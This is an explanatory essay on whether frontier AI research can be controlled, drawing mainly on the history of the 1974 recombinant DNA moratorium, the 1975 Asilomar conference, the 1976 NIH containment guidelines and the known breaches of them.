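# Can AI research be controlled? The evidence from Asilomar, human genetic enhancement and other restricted sciences

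## What does it mean to control a field of research?

Controlling research means using rules, funding conditions, professional agreements or criminal law to decide which experiments scientists do and how they do them. Much of this is routine. Ethics committees review studies on human subjects, and governments license laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) is over whether anyone could slow or halt a whole line of research that many capable people want to pursue and that may bring wealth and power to whoever leads it.

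Some people close to AI research think nobody could control it. In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called humanity's passage through them "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Quartz, he argues that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to slow down reliably. People who think control is possible usually cite two examples from biology. In 1975, biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed on limits to a new kind of genetic experiment. Scientists have also talked for decades about improving human beings by altering the genes they pass on, but hardly anyone has tried.

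### Recombinant DNA and frontier AI models

Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually to copy it inside a living cell. One enzyme cuts a gene out of a longer strand, and another joins it into a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies it every time the cell divides. Drug companies make human insulin this way. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that a bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin, for example, might escape from the laboratory and multiply.

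Changing human heredity is a separate activity that draws on the same knowledge. In heritable editing, a scientist changes the genes of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that the change can pass to descendants. The aim may be to prevent a disease. Genetic enhancement aims instead to raise a trait such as height or intelligence above the ordinary range.

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, begins as an enormous set of random numbers called weights. Developers run text, computer code and images through it, the model predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This goes on for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program can score. The finished model is a computer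 file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can copy and run it. Developers measure the effort in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Much of AI research aims at algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

### Four arguments that research is beyond control

"You can't control research" covers several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

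In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could supply. He reasons that general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make even a neglected route to a capability so easy that a tiny effort will complete it. He says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology stayed too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people never developed one that they could have developed, even though science in general went on.

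If Bostrom's conjecture is right, restrictions delay discoveries and change their order, but none lasts forever. The conjecture sets no time limit, so even a ban that collapsed after two hundred years would not be evidence against it, and half a century of biology can hardly test it. It is also a weaker objection to controlling AI than it sounds. Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities forward, and he points out that having a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. People who want more time to make AI safe are asking for delay and a better order of discoveries, and both are possible even if the conjecture is true.

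Another argument is that stopping one laboratory or one country gains little, because somebody else is already close to the same discovery. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton generalised from such cases. He hypothesised that "discoveries in science are, in principle, potential multiples" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014) and that the solitary discovery is the exception that needs explaining.

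Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton on citation data. They used an index that is high when later papers cite a given paper without also citing the work it built on, a sign that it has displaced that work:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of papers that cite only the paper itself, $N_j$ the number that cite both it and its references, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. The team took 12,564 highly cited, high-scoring papers published between 1900 and 2020 and looked for other papers that had displaced the same predecessor. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within a few years of their publication. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

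The data do not justify calling discoveries inevitable. Two papers that supersede the same predecessor may contain different discoveries. One of the main checks on this found that high-scoring papers shared a field with the work they displaced 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but the check is coarse because a field is as broad as molecular biology. The sample also includes only published discoveries, so it cannot show what happens to an idea that a rule discourages everyone from pursuing.

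Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, distinguishes typical ideas from those whose importance is obvious in advance. The rate of simultaneous discovery was roughly 2 to 3% in both a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics and a near-complete record of protein structures from 1999 to 2017. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is $p$ in each following year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is $(1-p)^{20}$, or 67% if $p$ is 2% and 54% if $p$ is 3%. For ideas whose importance is obvious in advance, Clancy tries a $p$ of 10%, which lowers the figure to 12%. The protein data support treating such ideas differently, since the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

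AI is clearly one of the ideas that attract many researchers. But $p$ depends on how many people are looking and how much money they have, so a restriction that covers all of them lowers it. Multiple discovery is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory's restraint will achieve much, but a much weaker reason to doubt a restriction that everybody keeps.

People also argue that scientific discoveries cannot be unlearned. If so, research controls can work only before a discovery, and afterwards only the use of the knowledge can be controlled. The best-known reply concerns nuclear weapons, the hardest case. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that bomb design depends on skills that no document fully captures. If design work stops and the designers train no successors, the weapons have in a qualified sense been uninvented,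 and a later programme would have to reinvent much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) built on the idea, treating disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. How well this applies to another field depends on how much of its know-how is stored in files. In AI, a trained model's weights are stored in files, which remain after the people who built it retire.

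The remaining argument, about timing, comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, people could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because firms and users have adapted to the technology. Writers on AI policy often add the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. If this argument is right, restrictions should come either early, on thin evidence, or late, against organised opposition.

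*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He recommended that society make choices that are easy to reverse, keep several technical options alive, be wary of very large units with long lead times, and keep looking for mistakes after the decision. Genus and Stirling fault him for not explaining who should take part in such decisions, or how to give them any influence. His dilemma is hard to reconcile with the blunter claim that nobody can control research, since half of it assumes that control is feasible, though hard to justify, at an early stage, and research is about as early as a stage can be.

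### Russell's counterexamples

The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws on the biological cases in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), under the heading "You can't control research". He first complains that this objection changes the subject, because most people who discuss the risks of AI are not proposing to curtail research. They want attention paid to what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues exactly the objective its designers gave it, with disastrous results. Similarly, an engineer who worries about containment failure at a nuclear plant is not trying to ban nuclear physics. Russell concedes that preventing superintelligent AI altogether would require some constraint on research.

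Russell writes that meetings at Asilomar in 1973 and 1975 led to a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments and then to safety guidelines scaled to the risk of each experiment, with a few classes of work judged too hazardous to allow. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, put the recommendations into effect. Russell says that in 2000 the NIH barred funding approval for any alteration of the human germline, meaning changes that descendants inherit, and that over fifty countries then prohibited it by law. He also describes the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's announcement in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births. Even so, Russell judges the consensus "almost completely successful" and says that the research has neither gone underground nor moved to countries without rules.

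Russell's verdict for AI is "mixed". He thinks the episode shows that people can hold back from an area of research with huge potential. But germline alteration is easy to identify, needs specialised equipment and human subjects, and falls within reproductive medicine, which regulators already watch closely. General-purpose AI has none of these features, and Russell added in 2019 that nobody had yet suggested a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research. Readers have sometimes simplified his argument. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, presents the passage as a flat rebuttal, in which an expert says nobody can control research and Russell lists obvious examples of people controlling it.

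The passage also conflates two histories with different outcomes. Recombinant DNA research went ahead under rules, while scientists mostly refrained from germline alteration. Because germline alteration was prohibited and rare, Russell concludes that the prohibitions worked. He does not ask how many people had both the means and the wish to do it.

### Research, development and deployment

A restriction can apply to research, development or deployment. Research seeks new knowledge or methods, development turns them into something that works, and deployment puts the result to use. Cutting and joining DNA to see what a gene does is research, engineering a bacterium that yields insulin reliably is development, and selling the insulin is deployment. The stages are harder to separate in AI, because a large training run can be an experiment and also produce the product.

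The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), reviewed four decades of experience and found that it refutes the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. Risks from research itself were among those that societies handled best. He cites recombinant DNA, experiments that made dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible, and fears that new particle colliders might set off a catastrophe. In each case people knew very little about the risk but had strong means of control. Public agencies funded much of the work and could attach conditions, privately funded scientists tended to follow their lead, and the researchers formed a small community whose members knew one another. Parson acknowledges that luck may also explain why nothing terrible happened.

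He puts AI in a different group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. These are weakly defined technologies, where a single name covers many activities with different risks. Rules based on the name restrict too much or too little, and small advances escape them, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because they either have harmless uses too or do not match any identifiable harm, and would rather focus on capabilities.

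Restrictions also differ in whether they steer research or curtail it. Steering changes how scientists do research, or in what order, for instance by requiring a sealed laboratory or funding safety work first. Curtailing reduces or stops the research. A moratorium curtails research temporarily, and the guidelines that replace it may only steer it. Much of the disagreement over precedents arises because people cite a case of steering as proof that curtailing is possible, or respond to a proposal to steer as if it were a ban.

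### Four tests

Four questions help in judging whether a case shows that people can control research.

When we ask whether anyone adopted a restriction, we should also ask who adopted it and what it covered, since a rule for grant holders doesn't bind private companies. People can also hold back without a rule. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that for centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

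One test of a restriction on research is whether the people it covers obey it. Compliance is easy to overestimate when nobody is checking, and scientists who never wanted to do an experiment give up nothing by obeying a ban on it. The informative cases are those in which somebody had the skill, money and motive to break the restriction.

We should judge how long a restriction lasted by what it was for. A permanent prohibition that lapses after ten years has failed, but a pause that was meant to end once safety rules were in place has not failed when it ends. Duration also matters for Bostrom's conjecture, because only a restriction that never ends could contradict it.

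The hardest question to answer is whether a restriction changed the outcome, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Partial evidence comes from countries or companies that the rule did not reach, from what scientists did once it lapsed, and from whether the work was technically feasible and in demand while it was in force. Maas warns of a bias towards pessimism, because arms-control failures are memorable while weapons that nobody built get little attention, and observers then assume that the abandoned technology could never have worked. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. But he also grants that restraint sometimes came from a belief that the technology would not work or would cost too much, in which case a prohibition in force at the time would deserve little of the credit.

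## What did the Asilomar meeting stop, and what did it allow?

Biologists put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in July 1974. The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 ended that moratorium and let most of the work go ahead. Russell's summary, in which meetings at Asilomar led to a moratorium, gets the order of events wrong.

### The experiment that Berg gave up

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was looking for a way to study how genes work in animal cells. Biologists already used viruses that infect bacteria to carry genes from one bacterium to another, and Berg hoped to do the same in animal cells with a monkey virus called SV40. Virologists knew that SV40 readily turned human cells in a culture dish malignant, according to Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Getting other genes into SV40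 proved hard. In the meantime Berg suggested that Janet Mertz, a graduate student, put SV40 genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) to see whether it took them up and used them.

Mertz described the plan in the summer of 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer-causing DNA through the population, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he urged Mertz and her fellow students to give up part of the scientist's right "to follow his nose without regard to consequences". Berg was indignant when Pollack raised the matter with him, but after talking it over with other scientists, he called off the experiment in early 1972.

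He gave up only the step of putting tumour-virus DNA into a living bacterium that would copy it. His group still made recombinant DNA later that year, joining bacterial genes to SV40 DNA in a test tube to produce the first man-made DNA hybrid.

Andrew Lewis, at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had developed hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, and other scientists were asking for samples. By custom, he was expected to share them once he had published. Lewis thought the hybrids were dangerous and wanted to send them only to laboratories that could handle them safely. He asked his superiors for guidance in November 1972, and they agreed that he should limit distribution.

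In January 1973 Berg, Pollack and others gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of biological research. This was the first of the two meetings that Russell mentions. According to Peterson, the participants talked mainly about viruses and only incidentally about recombinant DNA. They agreed that scientists should learn more about the risks before doing recombinant DNA work on a large scale.

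### From a letter of concern to a moratorium

Berg's way of joining DNA was slow and needed several unreliable enzymes. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, developed an easy technique, which Berg later said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". It used an enzyme of Boyer's that leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA, and these join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer without telling Berg, and they used the technique to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*.

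Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a regular scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Most of those present voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that scientists might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not propose stopping any research.

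The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. By then scientists were writing to Berg and Cohen to ask for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the tumour-virus experiment Berg had abandoned two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. When the committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, its members quickly agreed to call for a temporary halt.

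Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which appeared that July, they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to form toxins, where the strain did not already have it, or plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature;
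- joining all or part of the DNA of an animal virus, whether or not the virus causes cancer, to a plasmid, to other viral DNA or to anything else that copies itself.

The signatories were less strict about joining fragments of animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. They wrote that scientists should weigh such plans "carefully", because many animal cells contain DNA sequences that also occur in certain tumour viruses. Morrow's frog experiment was of this kind, so anyone who had thought about the risk could have repeated it without breaking the moratorium. The letter put no limit on joining harmless genes from one bacterium to another.

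Berg's committee asked scientists to put off two classes of experiment for a limited time, but later accounts often describe a broader halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, for instance, refers to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research and says that scientists observed it universally. Some laboratories may well have stopped more than the committee asked them to, but the universal compliance that people cite was with the narrower request.

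The letter is vague about how long the halt should last. Near the beginning, the signatories say it should last until scientists have evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. By the end, they ask only for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions, which is a weaker condition. They acknowledge that they are acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists may have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile experiments. They also ask for an NIH advisory committee to draw up guidelines and for an international meeting early in 1975.

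### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not ask governments to send official representatives. Four lawyers also attended, according to the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). Most of the people writing the rules would therefore have to follow them.

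The organisers gave most of the programme to technical questions, such as how plasmids and gut bacteria behave outside the laboratory and what might happen when a bacterium copies DNA from viruses or animals. Working groups had drafted proposals in advance. In their free time, some participants also held workshops on designing bacteria and plasmids that could not survive if they escaped. The organisers later gave these workshops some of the credit for the near-unanimous agreement at the end.

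For much of the meeting, agreement looked unlikely. Watson had turned against the moratorium soon after signing the letter and wanted it lifted even if no guidelines replaced it. Nobody could measure the risks, so nobody could show which category a given experiment belonged in. On the last evening the lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if somebody got hurt. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits, because that was a decision for society.

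The organisers drafted a provisional statement late that night. In the morning the participants debated it section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority backed the main recommendation, that most of the research should proceed under conditions that minimised the risk. After the meeting, Berg and his fellow organisers redrafted the statement, taking in written comments, so the participants never voted on the exact text that was published. The organisers also left out a section that the participants had not got round to discussing, but they still thought a way of monitoring compliance would be useful and sent the Academy an outline of one.

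Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in bacterial genetics, voted against the organisers' document. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) mentions only Watson and Lederberg. The dissenters thought the statement went too far, and warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. Seven months earlier, Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

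Grace also reports that the organisers explicitly excluded two subjects, the military use of recombinant DNA and the genetic engineering of human beings. Mertz had already worried in 1971 that her work might be a step towards eugenics, and Distillations says that fears of biological warfare came up in conversation at the meeting. The meeting included a session on ethics and law, but its recommendations deal with accidents. Precautions such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria do very little to stop a government that wants a weapon. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about controlling deliberate misuse.

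### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) bases its recommendations on the principles that scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means keeping an organism from escaping. Physical containment uses laboratory barriers and careful procedure, while biological containment uses weakened bacteria and plasmids that can hardly multiply outside the experiment. The organisers thought biological containment contributed more.

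The scientists at Asilomar set out four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. In 1976 the NIH kept the four levels for physical containment and labelled them P1 to P4.

| Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes, such as laboratory coats, no eating and prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | P2 | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, special care with work that throws droplets into the air |
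| Moderate risk | P3 | Gloves, safety cabinets, and air pressure below that of the surrounding building so that air flows inwards |
| High risk | P4 | Air locks, changes of clothing, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

At the moderate level, the 1975 statement also called for bacteria and plasmids that were appreciably less able to multiply outside the laboratory. At the high level, it called for ones that had passed rigorous tests.

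After Asilomar, most of the work that the 1974 letter had put on hold could go ahead. Scientists could join animal-virus DNA to plasmids in a moderate-risk laboratory, usually with a weakened host bacterium. They could extend the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens under moderate or high containment, depending on how dangerous the organism was. But the rules for ordinary animal DNA became tighter. In 1974 scientists only had to think carefully before copying it, but now they needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host to copy DNA from a mammal or bird, because it might contain hidden viruses. Biologists were still building those hosts in February 1975, so experiments that required them had to wait.

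The meeting recommended against three kinds of experiment with the containment then available: copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products.

The organisers acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so the precautions should start strict and change as knowledge improved. Until national bodies produced their own codes, the statement was advice to individual scientists.

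### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974. The committee met straight after Asilomar and recommended using the conference statement as interim rules, which the NIH accepted. Writing permanent rules took sixteen months. Most people who wrote to criticise the July 1975 draft thought it too lax, so the committee appointed a new subcommittee to revise it. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976, sent some questions back to the committee, and issued the guidelines on 23 June. NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

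The original NIH guidelines also had a narrower reach than the Asilomar statement, which addressed scientists everywhere. They bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the rules to their own grantees. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, though officials expected most to comply.

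The main addition was a scale for biological containment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that the scale was based on K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK1 meant K12 with existing plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2, biologists had to disable the bacterium, the plasmid or both, for example by making the bacterium depend on special nutrients. Laboratory tests then had to show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the foreign DNA outside specially designed laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

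Singer reckoned that a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria that just met the EK2 standard, the expected number still able to pass on the foreign DNA would be

$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-5}$$

or about one for every 100,000 such accidents. Volume changes the sum. Ten litres of dense culture can hold around $10^{13}$ bacteria, and the same survival rate would leave 100,000 of them.

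Another reason the NIH expected escaped bacteria to die out was that useless foreign genes slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that an organism making up 90% of a population, but growing 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart, would fall to one in a million after about 200 generations. At one generation an hour, that takes eight or nine days. The argument fails when the foreign gene helps the bacterium, and the NIH gave antibiotic resistance as an example.

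Every experiment with *E. coli* received both a physical level and a biological level. The strictest requirements applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist breaks up all of an organism's DNA and copies the fragments without knowing which genes they contain. Every row of this table except the last is about shotgun experiments.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
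| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Stricter containment on one scale could partly make up for weaker containment on the other, as the last two rows show. A scientist who had purified a fragment to 99%, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could drop one step on either scale. For a fragment of bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. Primate DNA was near the top because it was the most likely to work in human cells or to contain viruses that infect people. The committee was closely divided on some assignments, and split eight to four over whether to relax the rules for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates.

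This was mostly steering, in the previous section's terms, but a requirement that nobody can meet stops research as effectively as a ban. No EK3 system existed in 1976, and Fredrickson acknowledged that certification was far enough away to place a moratorium on any experiment that needed an EK3 system. The committee had certified the first EK2 system only that spring.

The NIH prohibited more than the Asilomar meeting had. It kept the three exclusions from 1975, although its committee could now approve larger volumes for work of direct benefit to society. It also prohibited experiments with DNA from cancer viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, and experiments likely to make a plant disease more virulent or able to infect new species. Scientists could not give microbes resistance to a drug if the microbes were not known to acquire it naturally and it could compromise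 the drug's use in medicine or farming. Nor could they deliberately release any organism containing recombinant DNA, however harmless it seemed. Singer concedes that P4 laboratories and disabled bacteria might have contained the most dangerous recombinants well enough, but the NIH prohibited these recombinants because the consequences of a failure could be so severe. British guidelines of the same year did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

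Some critics doubted the whole approach. In comments attached to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that some organisms would escape under any rules and that nobody could recall them, whereas a government can stop the production of a pesticide. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt thought physical containment depended too much on people not making mistakes. He would have relied on it only where there was no risk, and on biological containment everywhere else.

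### Berg's experiment under the 1976 rules

Suppose a scientist with an NIH grant had wanted to carry out the plan Berg dropped in 1972, to copy SV40 DNA in *E. coli*. The 1974 letter would have ruled out the experiment for combining animal-virus DNA with a plasmid. In 1976 the scientist would first have checked the list of prohibited experiments. SV40 was not on the list because the National Cancer Institute classed the virus as a low-risk cancer virus, although it causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Some people had urged Fredrickson to ban its use for carrying genes into animal cells. He refused, partly because researchers knew so much about the virus. It had contaminated early polio vaccines, and millions of people had received it in the 1950s without apparent harm.

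The scientist would then look up animal viruses and find a choice between P4 with EK2 and P3 with EK3. Since there was no EK3 system, only P4 with EK2 was possible. By January 1977 the NIH had certified one disabled strain of *E. coli*, x1776, for use with either of two plasmids, as well as one modified bacterial virus. P4 laboratories were also scarce, so many universities would have had to send their scientists elsewhere.

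The grant application had to include an estimate of the hazards, a description of the containment and certification that suitable facilities and trained staff were available. A biohazards committee at the scientist's institution inspected the laboratory, but the NIH did not require it to judge whether the proposed level of containment was right. The NIH's scientific reviewers made that judgment, and they referred any disagreement they could not settle with the applicant to the advisory committee or to the NIH office in charge of recombinant DNA. Once work began, the scientist was responsible for day-to-day safety and had to report accidents and serious illnesses.

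With approval, the scientist could insert the SV40 DNA into a plasmid and grow the disabled bacteria behind air locks, showering on the way out. If tests showed that the resulting bacteria contained no harmful parts of the virus, the work could move to a P3 laboratory, still with an EK2 host.

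## Why did biologists obey, and did the restrictions work?

There is no known breach of the 1974 moratorium. Cook-Deegan reports none in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission that was considering human cloning in 1997. Grace concludes that scientists universally kept to the moratorium, even though many disagreed with it.

Most of this evidence comes from the people who organised the halt. Grace's sources for universal compliance are later recollections by Berg and Singer. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, although anyone who had made a forbidden plasmid would have found it awkward to publish the result. Some scientists did give something up by complying. Baltimore put aside his own polio studies with the new technique, according to Distillations, and the scientists who had been telephoning Berg for materials evidently had experiments in mind. So some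 scientists were able to do the work and wanted to, and as far as anyone knows they waited.

### Breaches of the NIH guidelines

The 1976 guidelines have a slightly worse record. Early in 1977 several laboratories were racing to copy a mammalian gene in bacteria. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a group under Walter Gilbert at Harvard were both after the rat insulin gene. Ullrich wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that made the work much easier. The NIH's advisory committee approved it provisionally in mid-January, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, which he had not yet done. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich heard of the approval through a chain of telephone calls and apparently didn't know that certification was a separate step. Peter Seeburg, who was working on rat growth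 hormone at UCSF, used the same plasmid.

Ullrich learned on 4 February that the plasmid had no certificate. By 2 March he had confirmed that he had the gene. On 19 March, after his laboratory chief had discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a less convenient plasmid that the NIH certified in April, and UCSF announced the achievement on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. The NIH certified pBR322 in July, after tests showed that it was safer than the plasmid Ullrich had switched to.

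A reporter at the journal Science made the breach public on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported soon afterwards that scientists were asking how the UCSF group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The breach endangered nobody, but the people who knew about it kept quiet for six months while Congress was debating whether scientists could police themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure might have led to a stricter law. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on the findings of the university's and the NIH's investigations. That ruling was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

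Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, and he openly called the dangers "imaginary". After an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, the NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. It found that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout. Thomas had the skill to ignore the guidelines and thought them pointless, so his compliance is better evidence that the restrictions worked than the compliance of a scientist who shared Berg's worries.

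Cook-Deegan describes only one deliberate violation. In July 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients with an inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's ethics committee had not approved the experiment and rejected his proposal the day after he finished. He had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. The guidelines applied abroad because they covered any molecule made with federal research money. Cline had to resign as department head, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the NIH's report on his conduct to new applications.

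Cook-Deegan counts UCSF and Cline as the only known violations, but there was at least one other. AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reports that Samuel Ian Kennedy, at the University of California, San Diego, admitted to accidentally copying a virus in violation of the guidelines.

By 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, so three known breaches are not many. More may have gone unnoticed, since the NIH office in charge admitted it was "desperately understaffed" and newspapers and journals did much of the exposing. Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work, but that isolated individuals may violate them. This level of compliance is good enough when a single breach does little harm.

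### Why scientists complied

Funding explains much of why scientists followed the guidelines. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90% of research funding, and that two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, required their scientists to follow the same rules. The NIH enforced the guidelines, which did not have the force of law, by requiring each institution to sign a contract that put its grants at risk if it broke them.

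However, the NIH did not attach such a condition to its grants during the moratorium, and scientists complied anyway. At most, funding influenced them in 1974 because they expected rules to follow. On the day Berg announced the moratorium to the press, the NIH's director said he would act promptly on the committee's recommendations, so scientists could see that rules from their main funder were coming.

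Legal liability later became a concern too. On the last evening at Asilomar, a warning about it unsettled the scientists. It came mainly from Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had heard about the meeting and asked Berg to let him speak. The scientists also realised that the Secretary of Labor was responsible for workplace safety and could send inspectors to a laboratory unannounced. Dworkin recalled that lawyers would have found all this elementary, but his audience found it "novel, shocking and frightening". Richard Roblin, one of the organisers, thought the session made some scientists readier to accept rules, preferably from the NIH. Sinsheimer was dismayed that they seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving someone cancer. The talk helps to explain why the meeting agreed on restrictions the next morning, but not why biologists had complied for the previous seven months.

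Fear of legislation worked in a similar way. At Asilomar the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that if the scientists did nothing, the public would think them self-serving and the government would step in. The threat became serious only in 1977, when Congress was considering bills. Scientists who resented the NIH's committee could then compare it with the politicians' proposals.

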